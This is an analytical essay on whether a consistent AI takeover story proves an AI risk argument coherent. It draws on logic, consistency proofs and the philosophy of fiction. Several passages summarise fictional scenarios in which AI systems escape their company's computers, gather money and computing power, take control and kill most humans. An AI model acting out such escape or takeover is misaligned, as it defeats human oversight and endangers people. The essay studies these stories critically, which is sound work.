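# Does a consistent AI takeover story prove that an AI risk argument is coherent?

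## What is claimed when a takeover story is said to show that an AI risk argument is coherent?

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Proponents reason that such a system might end up with goals its makers never intended, and that it would be able to take power from humans to pursue them. They often make the point in a sentence or two, without saying what would happen along the way. A short, general statement that a superintelligent AI could take over is an *outline claim*. A *takeover story* fills in an outline claim with a written sequence of specific events that ends with an AI in control. Several writers have published such stories since 2021, partly because critics doubted that the outline described anything definite. If someone can tell a takeover story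 from beginning to end without contradiction, what does that show about the argument?

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for AI risk to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper, Svarc writes out the conclusion as a third line: AI systems will go on to destroy humanity.

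"Extremely powerful" means having capabilities that could threaten humanity's survival, and the time frame is a few thousand years. "Destroy" covers extinction, but also a drastic and very long fall in population, or a loss of autonomy so deep that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover AI systems holding political control while leaving people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. So a takeover story in which an AI captured every government and then left people alone would not make the second premise true.

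Both premises are about what will happen, whereas an outline claim is only about what could happen. Anyone who thinks AI could take over and destroy humanity thinks the two premises could be true together. A critic can agree that they could both be true and still reject one of them. Several critics, though, have objected that the outline claim has too little detail for anyone to judge whether it is true.

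### Why critics find the outline too thin

Svarc's complaint concerns the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will probably form goals that conflict with human goals. Svarc answers that such conflict need not lead to destruction, and compares AI systems to nation-states. States pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, but nobody concludes from this alone that they will wipe out humanity. Anyone drawing that conclusion would need to describe a mechanism, perhaps one involving nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Svarc finds no "concrete story" in the paper that leads from AI systems with conflicting goals to the end of humanity.

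In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne express sympathy with the general point. They note that peace between states depends on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and they doubt that humans could deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that they never considered their challenges to be proofs, and that they had set out to think through how humanity might survive, not to list the ways it might fail to. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't fill the gap Svarc found, because the point about deterrence removes one reason to expect restraint without describing a course of events.

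Dubber and Lazar (2025) raise a different objection in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They write that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", without specifying how a system with the wrong goals would cause large-scale damage. They object that researchers have concentrated on showing that catastrophe is *conceivable*, which gives no guidance on what to do, but they do not call the loss-of-control claim incoherent. A reader who takes this view already grants most of what a merely consistent story could establish, and wants a different kind of evidence.

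*On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the popular form of the complaint, "ok, but how exactly?", and the usual answer to it. An ordinary player cannot name the moves with which the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will win, but can be sure of losing. In the same way, nobody needs to know a superintelligence's method to foresee the result. The analogy has some force as a point about prediction. It helps less with coherence, because everyone knows the rules of chess and knows that they allow a win, while a doubter may be asking whether the world allows a takeover.

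### The stories and what their authors wanted from them

The research group AI Impacts came closest to treating stories as a test of the outline. The first purpose it listed for its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was to check that abstract views about the future of AI "have plausible concrete instantiations", meaning particular cases that fit the general description. It mentioned extinction scenarios and proposed safe scenarios in particular. Logicians use a similar method to show that a set of axioms is consistent, by exhibiting a model, a structure in which every axiom is true.

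Others doubted that they could produce such a case. In *What 2026 looks like*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes someone who wanted a year-by-year account leading to an intelligence explosion but did not know how to write an "internally consistent, plausible trajectory". That person saw consistency as an achievement that telling a story does not guarantee.

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is meant to help readers imagine a "hard takeoff", a very fast climb from ordinary to superhuman ability, using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them larger. In the story, a routine experiment at a fictional company produces, with some luck, a model that has a concept of itself. The model has read online stories about a rogue AI called Clippy, starts to suspect that it is Clippy, and acts as Clippy would. It escapes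 the company's computers, gathers money and computing power, and outgrows every rival within days, and humanity does not survive. Branwen presents the story as fiction grounded in the machine-learning research of the time.

*AI 2027* has a different aim. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, call their scenario a best guess, give their goal as predictive accuracy, and attach dates and numbers to the steps:

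- In mid-2025 companies sell AI agents that impress people but are unreliable.
- By early 2026 a fictional company, OpenBrain, improves its algorithms 50% faster with AI help than it would without.
- In early 2027 China steals the company's model, and over the course of that year AI systems that speed up AI research go from automating programming to superintelligence.

Then staff notice signs that the systems have goals of their own, a committee votes on whether to race on or slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, AI systems run nearly everything by 2030 and kill almost all humans. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, and humanity survives.

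In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked about the motive for *AI 2027*. Co-author Eli Lifland said that many people talked of "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while *AI 2027* was an attempt to guess what would actually happen. *AI 2027* was therefore not meant to prove that a takeover is possible. Still, anyone who forecasts a course of events is committed to its being consistent, because a contradictory one cannot happen.

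*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers its stories as answers to people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?". It sorts events that kill all or almost all humans into five types, according to who, if anyone, intends the killing, and tells one story for each. In the first story, nobody intends it: robots gain rights, jobs and votes until farming is no longer profitable and most people starve. The other four involve states whose automated armies escalate into world war, a robotics company at war with governments, small groups of people who want humanity gone, and AI systems that win control with the help of human allies and later dispose of the survivors. Critch and Tsimerman present these outcomes as possibilities to avoid, not as inevitable. Only the first and last stories end with machines in charge, so the other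 three describe AI catastrophes but not AI takeovers.

Their five categories are exhaustive, as they point out, because any such event either involves an intent to kill or does not. But this does not establish that an event in any of the categories is possible, so the stories have to show that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give over a third of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. They warn in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you pick this setup?* they add that stories are useful to "show how it all could hang together", but that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the company Mechanize, calls those arguments vague and complains that the book offers parables and a fictional AI where a reader would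 expect evidence. If Mechanize is right about the arguments, the Sable story cannot make up for their weakness, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on it.

### Consistent, valid and sound

A set of sentences is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from it. "The museum is open every day" and "the museum is closed on Mondays" are inconsistent. "The Seine flows through London" and "the Thames flows through Paris" are both false, but they are consistent because neither rules out the other. Adding a few facts from an atlas would produce a contradiction, so whether sentences are consistent depends on what else is in the set.

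An argument is *valid* if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true. This argument is valid regardless of the actual timetable: every bus on this route stops at the hospital, and the number 14 is on this route, so the number 14 stops at the hospital. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. This argument is sound: every leap year has 366 days, and 2024 was a leap year, so 2024 had 366 days.

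The two-premise argument is valid, and we can see this without a story, because "B" always follows from "A" and "if A, then B". The real dispute about AI risk is whether the argument is sound, and Cappelen and colleagues devote most of their paper to how one premise or the other might fail.

A takeover story cannot show that an argument is valid, because a valid argument's conclusion must hold in every case where its premises do, and a story describes only one case. A story can more easily show that an argument is invalid. If someone can tell a consistent story in which the premises hold and no takeover happens (a *counter-story*), then the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Svarc's example of nation-states is roughly a counter-story to the shorter inference from conflict to destruction, since nation-states have conflicting goals and humanity still exists.

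### What people mean by "coherent"

Someone who calls an AI risk argument coherent may mean that its premises do not contradict each other, which is what "internally consistent" means in the passage that Kokotajlo quotes. But "coherent" can also mean that the conclusion follows from the premises, and a critic who says that an argument "doesn't hang together" often means that the conclusion doesn't follow. Svarc makes this kind of objection, arguing that conflict does not necessarily bring destruction. Svarc never suggests that the two are incompatible.

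"Coherent" can also mean *intelligible*, meaning that the terms are clear enough for there to be something to assess. Cappelen and colleagues take up a challenge of this kind, which the philosopher David Chalmers has discussed. Intelligence may be a bundle of abilities, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, that do not add up to one score. If so, it is unclear what it means for a machine to be more intelligent than every human overall. They mention a way out, which they credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of imagining a being that has the thoughts of a human but computes a trillion times faster. A story that merely repeats the word "superintelligent" keeps whatever is unclear about it, so a story is more intelligible if it instead describes particular feats that readers understand.

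An unclear term can also make an argument invalid without making it inconsistent. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of "goal-directedness". Economic pressure may well favour AI systems that are goal-directed in one sense, and a system that is goal-directed in some sense may have a zealous drive to control the universe, but the two senses may differ. If they do, the conclusion does not follow, even though the premises may all be true and therefore consistent.

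### The reasoning from story to coherence

Laid out in steps, the reasoning that leads from a takeover story to the coherence of an outline claim is short:

1. The takeover story is consistent.
2. The outline claim is true in the story.
3. So the outline claim is consistent.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 has to accept step 3. If step 3 were false, the outline claim would lead to a contradiction. But the outline claim follows from the story (step 2), so the story would lead to the same contradiction, and step 1 would be false. In the running example, the outline claim is the two premises taken together. The doubts are about whether steps 1 and 2 are true and how much step 3 matters.

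Most of the difficulties are in step 1. A logician who exhibits a model of some axioms has a reason to call them consistent. A written story may be a model in that sense, or it may be only a longer list of claims that would itself need a proof of consistency. It also matters whether a story that reads smoothly can contain a contradiction, whether critics have found any in published stories, and how one could check. The answers may depend on the background theory, meaning the accepted mathematics, physics and economics that a checker adds to the story before looking for contradictions.

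Step 2 depends on detail, since a story in which the AI simply "gains control" at the decisive moment only repeats the outline. It also depends on how the second premise is worded. On the weakest reading, that premise is false only if AI systems become extremely powerful and humanity survives, so any story of extremely powerful AI that ends in humanity's destruction makes both premises true. Many readers will take the premise to make the stronger claim that extreme power would lead to destruction *however events went*. No single story can make that true, because it follows only one course of events. In *AI 2027*, for example, the race ending fits both premises on the weak reading, but in the slowdown ending humans are still alive alongside superintelligence when the story ends.

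Step 3 establishes coherence only in the sense of consistency. It doesn't settle which objections a consistent outline claim has answered, or what its defender has proved. It also doesn't settle whether a takeover is physically possible (compatible with the laws of physics, whatever the starting conditions) or realistic (compatible with the laws of nature and with the starting conditions, resources and time the world actually has).

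## How does exhibiting a model prove consistency in logic?

In logic, a *theory* is any set of sentences, whether or not anyone has a reason to believe them. Deriving a single contradiction from a theory shows that it is inconsistent. Consistency is harder to show, because failing to find a contradiction does not prove that none exists. Logicians usually prove consistency by exhibiting a model in which every sentence of the theory is true.

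### A theory of three sentences

Here is a small theory about people who write letters:

1. Everyone writes to someone.
2. Nobody writes to themselves.
3. Anyone who gets a letter writes back to the sender.

For a model we need some objects and a decision about who writes to whom. Let the objects be the numbers 0 and 1, and let 0 write to 1 and 1 write to 0. Numbers can't really write letters, but this doesn't matter. In this structure "writes to" just stands for a list of two ordered pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). We can now check the theory one sentence at a time:

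- Sentence 1 is true because 0 writes to 1 and 1 writes to 0, and there is nobody else.
- Sentence 2 is true because neither (0, 0) nor (1, 1) is on the list.
- Sentence 3 is true because each pair on the list also appears there in reverse.

A model rules out a contradiction because of how derivations work. A derivation is a finite series of lines, each of which is a sentence of the theory, a law of logic, or something that follows from earlier lines by a rule of proof. The rules *preserve truth*, meaning that if the earlier lines are true in a structure, the new line is true in it too. One such rule takes us from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B".

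So every derivation from our theory starts with lines that are true of 0 and 1, and every later line is true of them too. But a contradiction, such as "someone writes to themselves, and nobody writes to themselves", isn't true in any structure, so none of the infinitely many derivations from the theory can end in one. We only had to check three sentences to show this.

The same method can show that one sentence does not follow from others, such as sentence 3 from sentences 1 and 2. Suppose there are three objects, where 0 writes to 1, 1 writes to 2, and 2 writes to 0. Sentences 1 and 2 are true here, because everyone writes to someone and nobody writes to themselves, but sentence 3 is false, because nobody gets a reply. Sentence 3 is therefore *independent* of the other two, meaning that nobody can derive it from them. A counter-story is supposed to show in the same way that the conclusion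 of an argument about AI does not follow from its premises.

Some theories have no finite model. We get one by replacing sentence 3 with "if A writes to B, and B writes to C, then A writes to C". Suppose Ann writes to Bea. Bea has to write to someone other than herself, say Cat. By the new sentence, Ann also writes to Cat, so Cat can't be Ann, or Ann would be writing to herself. Cat has to write to someone too, and the same reasoning shows that this must be a fourth person, and so on without end. The theory does have an infinite model, in which the objects are the natural numbers and "writes to" means "is less than". Every number is less than some other number, no number is less than itself, and if *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c*, then *a* is less than *c*.

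But we can't check infinitely many numbers one by one, so here we rely on arithmetic. Dean (2020) recounts in *On consistency and existence in mathematics* that the mathematician David Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays discussed a theory of this form in 1934. They reserved the name "method of exhibition" for finite models, where we can point to each object. In their view, the infinite model established only that the theory is consistent if number theory is.

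### Hilbert's proof for geometry

Hilbert had used an infinite model of this kind in 1899, in *Foundations of Geometry*. His axioms for Euclidean geometry fall into five groups, which cover points lying on lines, the order of points along a line, parallels, congruence (sameness of length and angle) and continuity. The geometry has infinitely many points, because another point lies between any two.

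Hilbert built his model out of numbers. He started with the number 1 and allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the operation √(1 + ω²), where ω is any number already obtained. The numbers that anyone can reach in a finite number of these steps make up his domain. He then gave the geometrical words new meanings:

- A "point" is a pair of numbers (x, y).
- A "line" is a triple of numbers (u : v : w) in which u and v are not both zero. Only the proportions count, so (1 : −1 : 0) and (2 : −2 : 0) are the same line.
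- A point "lies on" a line when ux + vy + w = 0.

With these meanings, each axiom becomes a claim about numbers that we can try to prove. One axiom requires exactly one line through any two points. For example, a line through (0, 0) must have w = 0. If it also passes through (1, 1), then u + v = 0, so v = −u. Every triple that fits has the proportions 1 : −1 : 0, so exactly one line passes through both points. The same algebra works for any two points.

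The axiom of parallels allows only one line through a given point that never meets a given line. Two different lines never meet when their u and v are in the same proportion. A line parallel to (1 : −1 : 0) therefore has the form (1 : −1 : w), and if it passes through (0, 1), then w must be 1. For congruence, Hilbert used the formulas for sliding and rotating figures. Rotation involves numbers of the form √(a² + b²), which equals a√(1 + (b/a)²) when a is positive, so he needed the square root operation. Without it, a rotated point might fall outside the domain.

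Hilbert concluded that any contradiction in the geometry would also appear in the arithmetic of these numbers. Suppose someone derived a contradiction from the axioms. We could replace "point" with "pair of numbers", "line" with "triple of numbers", and so on throughout the derivation. Each axiom would become a theorem of arithmetic, and each step would still be correct, because the rules of proof do not depend on what "point" means. The last line would then be a contradiction about numbers, so arithmetic would be inconsistent.

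This proves only *relative consistency*, meaning that geometry is consistent if arithmetic is. Hilbert used the same approach to show that the axiom of parallels, which mathematicians had spent centuries trying to derive from the other axioms, is independent of them. He kept only the points inside a fixed sphere and redefined congruence, which gave a structure where every axiom holds except that one.

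The next question is whether arithmetic is consistent. In 1900 Hilbert called for a direct proof that did not rely on another theory. *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026) describes what became of this project. It grew more urgent when Bertrand Russell's paradox showed that set theory, in its original form, was inconsistent. In 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel announced his incompleteness theorems, the second of which is that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

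Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic in 1936, but he used an assumption that goes beyond arithmetic. Mathematicians went on using set theory without the proof that Hilbert had thought essential. A chain of relative consistency proofs thus has to stop at a theory that people trust for some other reason, such as long use without trouble. Sometimes that theory requires very little trust. Dean argues that later techniques can prove the geometrical theories in Hilbert's book consistent within a very weak arithmetic that few people doubt.

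### Frege's objections

The logician Gottlob Frege read Hilbert's book soon after it came out and wrote to him on 27 December 1899. For Frege, an axiom was a truth known without proof. Truths cannot contradict one another, so he saw no need to prove that axioms are consistent. Hilbert replied two days later that he had always said the reverse. Consistency was for him "the criterion of truth and existence", so if axioms do not contradict one another, they are true and the things they define exist.

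On 6 January 1900 Frege asked how anyone could show that a set of requirements contains no contradiction. The only way he knew was "to point to an object that has all those properties". In a 1903 essay, translated as *On the Foundations of Geometry* (1960), he explained that if we can produce a rectangle, then being a parallelogram does not conflict with having a right angle. Frege allowed that Hilbert's proofs worked in roughly this way, but he complained that Hilbert had produced an instance of something else.

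Frege held that consistency belongs to thoughts, which are what sentences express, and not to the sentences themselves. The axioms of geometry express thoughts about points and lines in space. If we reinterpret "point" to mean a pair of numbers, the same sentences express different thoughts, and proving the new thoughts consistent does not obviously prove anything about the old ones. In a July 1900 letter to the mathematician Heinrich Liebmann, Frege argued more generally that Hilbert had shown only that a wider area, which included Euclidean geometry as a special case, was free of contradiction, and that contradictions might appear when the area is narrowed again.

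In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, Patricia Blanchette gives the example of "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". These sentences ordinarily contradict each other, because a nightmare is a kind of dream. But if "Jones" stands for the number 7, "had a nightmare" for being prime, and "had a dream" for being greater than 12, both sentences are true, since 7 is prime and is not greater than 12. They are therefore consistent by Hilbert's test.

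A defender of Hilbert can answer that the theory should have included the sentence "everyone who has a nightmare has a dream". Once we add it, the structure with the number 7 is no longer a model, and neither is any other. This answer works when we know which connections of meaning to add. Frege thought we may not know, because careful analysis of a concept often reveals connections that nobody had noticed. The same worry applies to a takeover story that gives a word like "goal" a convenient new meaning.

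Frege never produced a hidden contradiction in Hilbert's axioms, and there is no evidence that he thought there was one. Scholars disagree about how good his objection was. According to Blanchette's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think he failed to see why Hilbert's method works. Others, including Blanchette, think he meant a different kind of consistency, one that depends on the meanings of words and that Hilbert's method does not establish. Logicians today mean roughly what Hilbert meant by "consistency", and Blanchette thinks they have sidestepped Frege's objection rather than answered it. This seems fair. The objection matters little in mathematics, where people can write the relevant connections between meanings into the axioms, but it matters more for sentences in everyday language.

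Frege also denied that consistency guarantees existence. We might find no contradiction in the idea of an intelligent, omnipresent, all-powerful being, but it does not follow that one exists. In his 1903 essay, he parodied Hilbert's style with two axioms about gods: every god is omnipotent, and there is at least one god. If laying down axioms could prove that something exists, these two would prove that God exists.

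By "true", Hilbert may have meant roughly "true in some structure", which is weaker than what Frege supposed. Dean finds some evidence for this in one of Hilbert's own examples, "every equation has a root", which is false of the real numbers but true of the complex numbers. Hilbert and Frege never cleared this up. Friedrich Kambartel, who edited the letters for *Gottlob Freges Briefwechsel* (1980), a German edition of Frege's correspondence, reports that Hilbert answered the January letter with a postcard citing pressure of work. Kambartel sides with Frege on the logic but admits that most mathematicians thought Frege had missed the point.

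### Why no general test for consistency exists

Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that every consistent *first-order* theory has a model, a result known as his *completeness theorem*. A theory is first-order if its "every" and "some" range only over objects, and not over sets or properties of objects. The theory about letters is first-order, and so are many mathematical theories. Such a theory is consistent exactly when it has a model, but a theory that also generalises over sets or properties can be consistent without having a model.

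The theorem partly supports Hilbert's slogan, since the consistency of a first-order theory guarantees that some structure fits it. But the structure need not contain the things the theory was meant to describe. Bernays later showed that every consistent theory with finitely many first-order sentences has a model made of natural numbers. If Frege's axioms about gods are consistent, they can be satisfied by treating numbers as the gods, so their consistency wouldn't show that any god exists.

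Gödel's theorem gives no general way to determine whether a first-order theory is consistent, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no such procedure exists. Turing showed how to write, for any computer program and input, a first-order sentence that is provable exactly when the program eventually stops. The negation of that sentence is therefore consistent exactly when the program runs for ever. A general test for consistency could then be used to work out which programs run for ever, and Turing had shown that no procedure can do this.

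We can list all the derivations from a theory, and if the theory is inconsistent we will eventually reach a contradiction. We can also go through all the finite structures, and if the theory has a finite model we will eventually find it. But some consistent theories, like the second version of the theory about letters, have only infinite models, and for those both searches go on forever. A mathematician may still find a consistency proof for a particular theory, as we did with the natural numbers, but no mechanical procedure can confirm the consistency of every consistent theory.

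Dean uses these results to argue that establishing consistency is as hard as it can be, in the precise sense that logicians call Π⁰₁-complete. If a routine calculation can check whether any given natural number has some property, then the question of whether *all* natural numbers have it can be mechanically translated into a question about whether a single first-order sentence is consistent. A general test for consistency would therefore answer every question of this kind. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have worked on since the eighteenth century.

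Frege had suspected something similar, and he mocked the idea that we would notice any contradiction straight away. If we did, we could prove Pythagoras's theorem by denying it and noticing that the denial contradicts the axioms of geometry, and every other proof would be just as easy. His argument doesn't prove that a general test is impossible, since there might be one nobody has found, but Dean credits him with anticipating Church and Turing by more than thirty years. Contradictions can also be very hard to derive in practice. Two of Church's students found one in an early version of his logic, and the full derivation ran to 162 printed pages.

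Consistency can also be proved without pointing to an instance, although Frege thought otherwise. Gentzen found a way to rewrite any derivation in pure first-order logic so that it contains only parts of its premises and its conclusion. A derivation of a contradiction from no premises would then have nothing to be built from, so no such derivation exists. Gentzen reasoned about the derivations themselves and needed no model. Methods like his are hard to extend to theories with substantial axioms of their own, and exhibiting a model remains the usual approach.

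### What the method needs

The examples above work because they meet four conditions. Whether a written story about AI can meet them is a separate question.

1. *The sentences are exact.* We have to know what would make each sentence true before we can check it against a structure. This does not require symbols. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, Blanchette points out that Hilbert wrote his axioms in ordinary German and never defined truth. His readers could still tell exactly what each axiom amounted to once "point" meant a pair of numbers.
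2. *The structure is fully determinate.* For any objects in it and any relation that the theory mentions, the description has to settle whether the relation holds. A list of two pairs does this for the letter writers. Hilbert's equation does it for infinitely many points and lines. If we had left open whether 1 writes to 0, sentences 1 and 3 would have been neither true nor false.
3. *We can check that the sentences are true in the structure.* A determinate structure does not guarantee this. The natural numbers settle whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but we can't find out just by looking at them. With a small finite structure we can go through every case, and with an infinite one we need a proof.
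4. *We trust the background theory.* Hilbert relied on arithmetic twice, to say that his numbers exist and to show that the axioms are true of them. An inconsistent background theory would be useless here, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. With its help someone could "prove" that any axioms at all are consistent, including contradictory ones.

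## Is a written story a model or only a longer list of claims?

A takeover story is a list of sentences, so logicians would call it a theory, not a model. In a model, every question we can ask in the theory's words has an answer. Stories leave most questions open, such as the colour of a hero's eyes or the number of hairs on her head (Williams 2011, *Incomplete fictions and Imagination*). In a takeover story, an AI might copy itself onto computers in forty countries, and readers might never learn which computers or who paid for the electricity. A list of sentences can settle everything about a subject as small as our two letter writers, but nobody could write such a list for a world of eight billion people.

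### What added detail does to a claim

If a story S entails an outline claim O, then O is consistent as long as S is. But any contradiction in O is also in S, and S may contain others. So before we can use S to show that O is consistent, we need to prove that S is consistent.

Adding detail to S does not supply that proof, as we can see by counting models. Suppose there are exactly two people, Ann and Bea. Each can write to nobody, herself, the other, or both, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible structures. The table shows how many are left as we add sentences to a list.

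| Sentence added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | 16 |
| Everyone writes to someone. | 9 |
| Nobody writes to themselves. | 1 |
| Ann does not write to Bea. | 0 |

Adding sentences to a list of claims can remove models but cannot create them. Any structure that makes the longer list true also makes the shorter one true, because the longer list contains every sentence on the shorter one. An inconsistent claim has no models, so adding detail cannot make it consistent.

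Suppose someone describes a barber who lives in a village and shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. If he shaves himself, he doesn't, and if he doesn't, he does. We could add that his name is Henri, that his shop is next to the church and that he lost a finger in the war. These details would make the village easier to picture, but it would still be impossible.

The table also shows how little we can conclude from an inconsistent story. With only two people, the three sentences contradict each other, yet nine structures make "everyone writes to someone" true. Similarly, a contradiction in a takeover story rules out only that story. If the AI builds its robots in a factory that has already burned down, the story is contradictory, but the AI could have used another factory. A contradiction in S counts against O only if it comes from something that every AI takeover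 story would have to include.

This makes an outline claim hard to refute by attacking stories. Finding a contradiction in each of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories would not show that the catastrophes they warn of are impossible, because each story is just one example of its type.

### Stories and possible worlds

The philosopher David Lewis provides the best case for comparing stories to models. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) proposed that a claim is true in a fiction if it is true in certain *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have been. These are the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ as little as possible from our own or, in another version of the account, from the world as the author's community believed it to be.

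In each world where someone tells Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable as known fact, the company that built Sable has an exact number of employees. That number varies between worlds, so no particular number is true in the story. Gravity works normally in all of these worlds, even if the story never mentions it, because a world with different gravity would differ from ours in a way the story doesn't require.

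On this view, a consistent story picks out a set of possible worlds that could each serve as a model, but the story is not itself a model. In the same way, the equation x² = 4 picks out 2 and −2 but is not itself a number. The equation x² = −1 looks similar, but no real number satisfies it. An inconsistent story likewise picks out no worlds, because there is no possible world where anyone could tell it as known fact. Lewis's account explains what a consistent story picks out, but we need some other way to find out whether a given story is consistent.

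Lewis thought that a story could sometimes prove that something is possible. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) finds it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar. If there could be, he writes, "a story could prove it", provided that the author worked it out more fully than philosophers usually work out their examples. This is plausible for beggars because readers can generally recognise dignity, so they can judge whether the character keeps it while begging. They are much worse placed to judge whether a superintelligent AI's plan would work. Lewis also warned that a fiction can combine things that could not all be true together, and so persuade us that something impossible is possible.

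Kendall Walton, another philosopher of fiction, denied that fictional worlds are possible worlds. Xhignesse, in *Imagining Fictional Contradictions*, quotes Walton writing in 1990 that they are "sometimes impossible and usually incomplete". Incompleteness is not much of a problem for Lewis, because he uses a set of worlds, which can differ on whatever the author left out. Impossibility is a more serious problem. Walton points out that anyone can tell a story about an elf who squares the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians have known since 1882 that this is impossible.

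Xhignesse disagrees with Walton and argues that contradictions cannot be true even in a story. On this view, what is true in a story depends not only on what the author writes but also on facts about the real world that readers bring to it, including the laws of logic. But on either view, the text alone does not show that the events in it are possible. If Walton is right, the elf squares the circle and the story is impossible, whereas if Xhignesse is right, the elf does not square the circle even in the story, whatever the author wrote. An author who writes that an AI "took control of every army on Earth" may likewise have described something impossible, or may have failed to describe anything.

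Philosophers still argue about Lewis's account. *Truth in Fiction Reprised* (2022) surveys the criticisms and concludes that the account can resist them if we develop it as Lewis suggested in 1983. Even so, a takeover story would have to be consistent to describe any possible world.

### Plantinga's free will defence

The closest precedent for using a story in this way comes from the philosophy of religion. J. L. Mackie and other philosophers had argued that anyone who believes both of the following claims is involved in a contradiction:

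- P: God is omniscient, omnipotent and wholly good.
- Q: Evil exists.

Plantinga (1977), in *God, Freedom, and Evil*, tries to show that two claims, P and Q, are compatible by finding a third claim, R, that is consistent with P and, together with P, entails Q. If R meets both conditions, P and R could both be true, and Q would then be true as well, so P and Q are compatible.

Plantinga illustrates the method with a behaviourist who believes that thinking is only movement of the larynx. The behaviourist holds that "Jones did not move his larynx after 30 April" (P) is inconsistent with "Jones did some thinking in May" (Q). For R, Plantinga suggests that Jones had an operation on his larynx on 30 April and spent part of May writing a paper on Kant. P and R appear to be consistent, and R entails Q because nobody can write a paper on Kant without thinking, so P and Q are consistent.

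A behaviourist could object to the word "appear". If thinking is just movement of the larynx, then someone with a motionless larynx cannot write a paper on Kant, and R is not consistent with P. The example will persuade most people because they are more confident that Jones could have written the paper than that the behaviourist's theory is true. But it doesn't prove, independently of that confidence, that P and R are consistent.

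In the case of God and evil, R comes from a story about free will. A world with free creatures who do more good than evil is more valuable than a world with no free creatures. God can create free creatures, but he cannot make them do only what is right, because then they would not be free. Some of them did wrong. Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne (1998), in *Transworld sanctity and Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, state R roughly as the claim that God created a world containing moral good, but it was not in his power to do so without creating one that also contained moral evil.

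Plantinga does not claim that R is true. He calls an attempt to give God's actual reason for permitting evil a *theodicy*, and an attempt to give a possible reason a *defence*. R does not even have to be plausible. According to Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, Plantinga only has to show that R is possible in itself and consistent with the other claims.

Plantinga describes his approach as "giving a model" and compares it to the proof that the parallel postulate is independent of Euclid's other axioms, but the comparison is only partly right. By his definition, a possible world is complete, meaning it includes or rules out every state of affairs. He calls the set of all propositions true in a world the *book* on that world. R is one proposition, and it belongs to many such books if it belongs to any. Plantinga never writes out a whole book. He gives a longer list of claims,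 and a takeover story is also such a list.

### Does R need a defence of its own?

Plantinga rejects the rule that we should presume a list of claims is consistent until someone finds a contradiction in it, even though the rule would have helped him. Nobody has shown that P and Q contradict each other, so under the rule, we would accept that they are consistent. But nobody has shown that Mackie's claim that they contradict each other is impossible either, so we would also accept that it is *possibly* true. A claim that some propositions are contradictory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so if it is possibly true, it is true. The rule therefore implies that P and Q are both consistent and inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to takeover stories, so a defender can't show that a story is consistent just by pointing out that critics have not yet found a contradiction in it.

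Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne therefore ask what reason we have to think that R is possible. In their view, if it is reasonable to withhold belief from any of the claims that make up Plantinga's defence, he has not *shown* that God and evil are compatible. They think it is quite reasonable to withhold belief from the claim that R is possible.

Plantinga's case for R depends on what he calls *transworld depravity*. In some possible worlds, a given person is free and always does what is right. The person is transworld depraved if they would have done something wrong whichever of these worlds God tried to bring about. If every possible person were like this, God could not create free people without some evil resulting. Plantinga thinks it is clearly possible that every possible person is like this.

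Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne answer with a rival idea, *transworld sanctity*. A person has transworld sanctity if the person would not have gone wrong, whichever of those worlds God tried to bring about. They then show that two claims about possibility cannot both be true:

1. Suppose it is possible that every possible person is transworld depraved. Then there is some world, W, where they all are.
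2. Suppose it is also possible that, *necessarily*, someone or other has transworld sanctity. Whatever is necessary holds in every world, so in W someone has transworld sanctity.
3. In W, that person is also transworld depraved, so the person both would and would not have gone wrong, which is a contradiction.

At most one of the suppositions is true, and Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne see no more reason to accept the first than the second. A friend replied that surely one person could be depraved in this way, and so could two, and so on, and asked why everyone could not be. They answered that we can imagine one world where Bill and Jane do not marry, then two such worlds, and so on, but it does not follow that there is no world where they marry.

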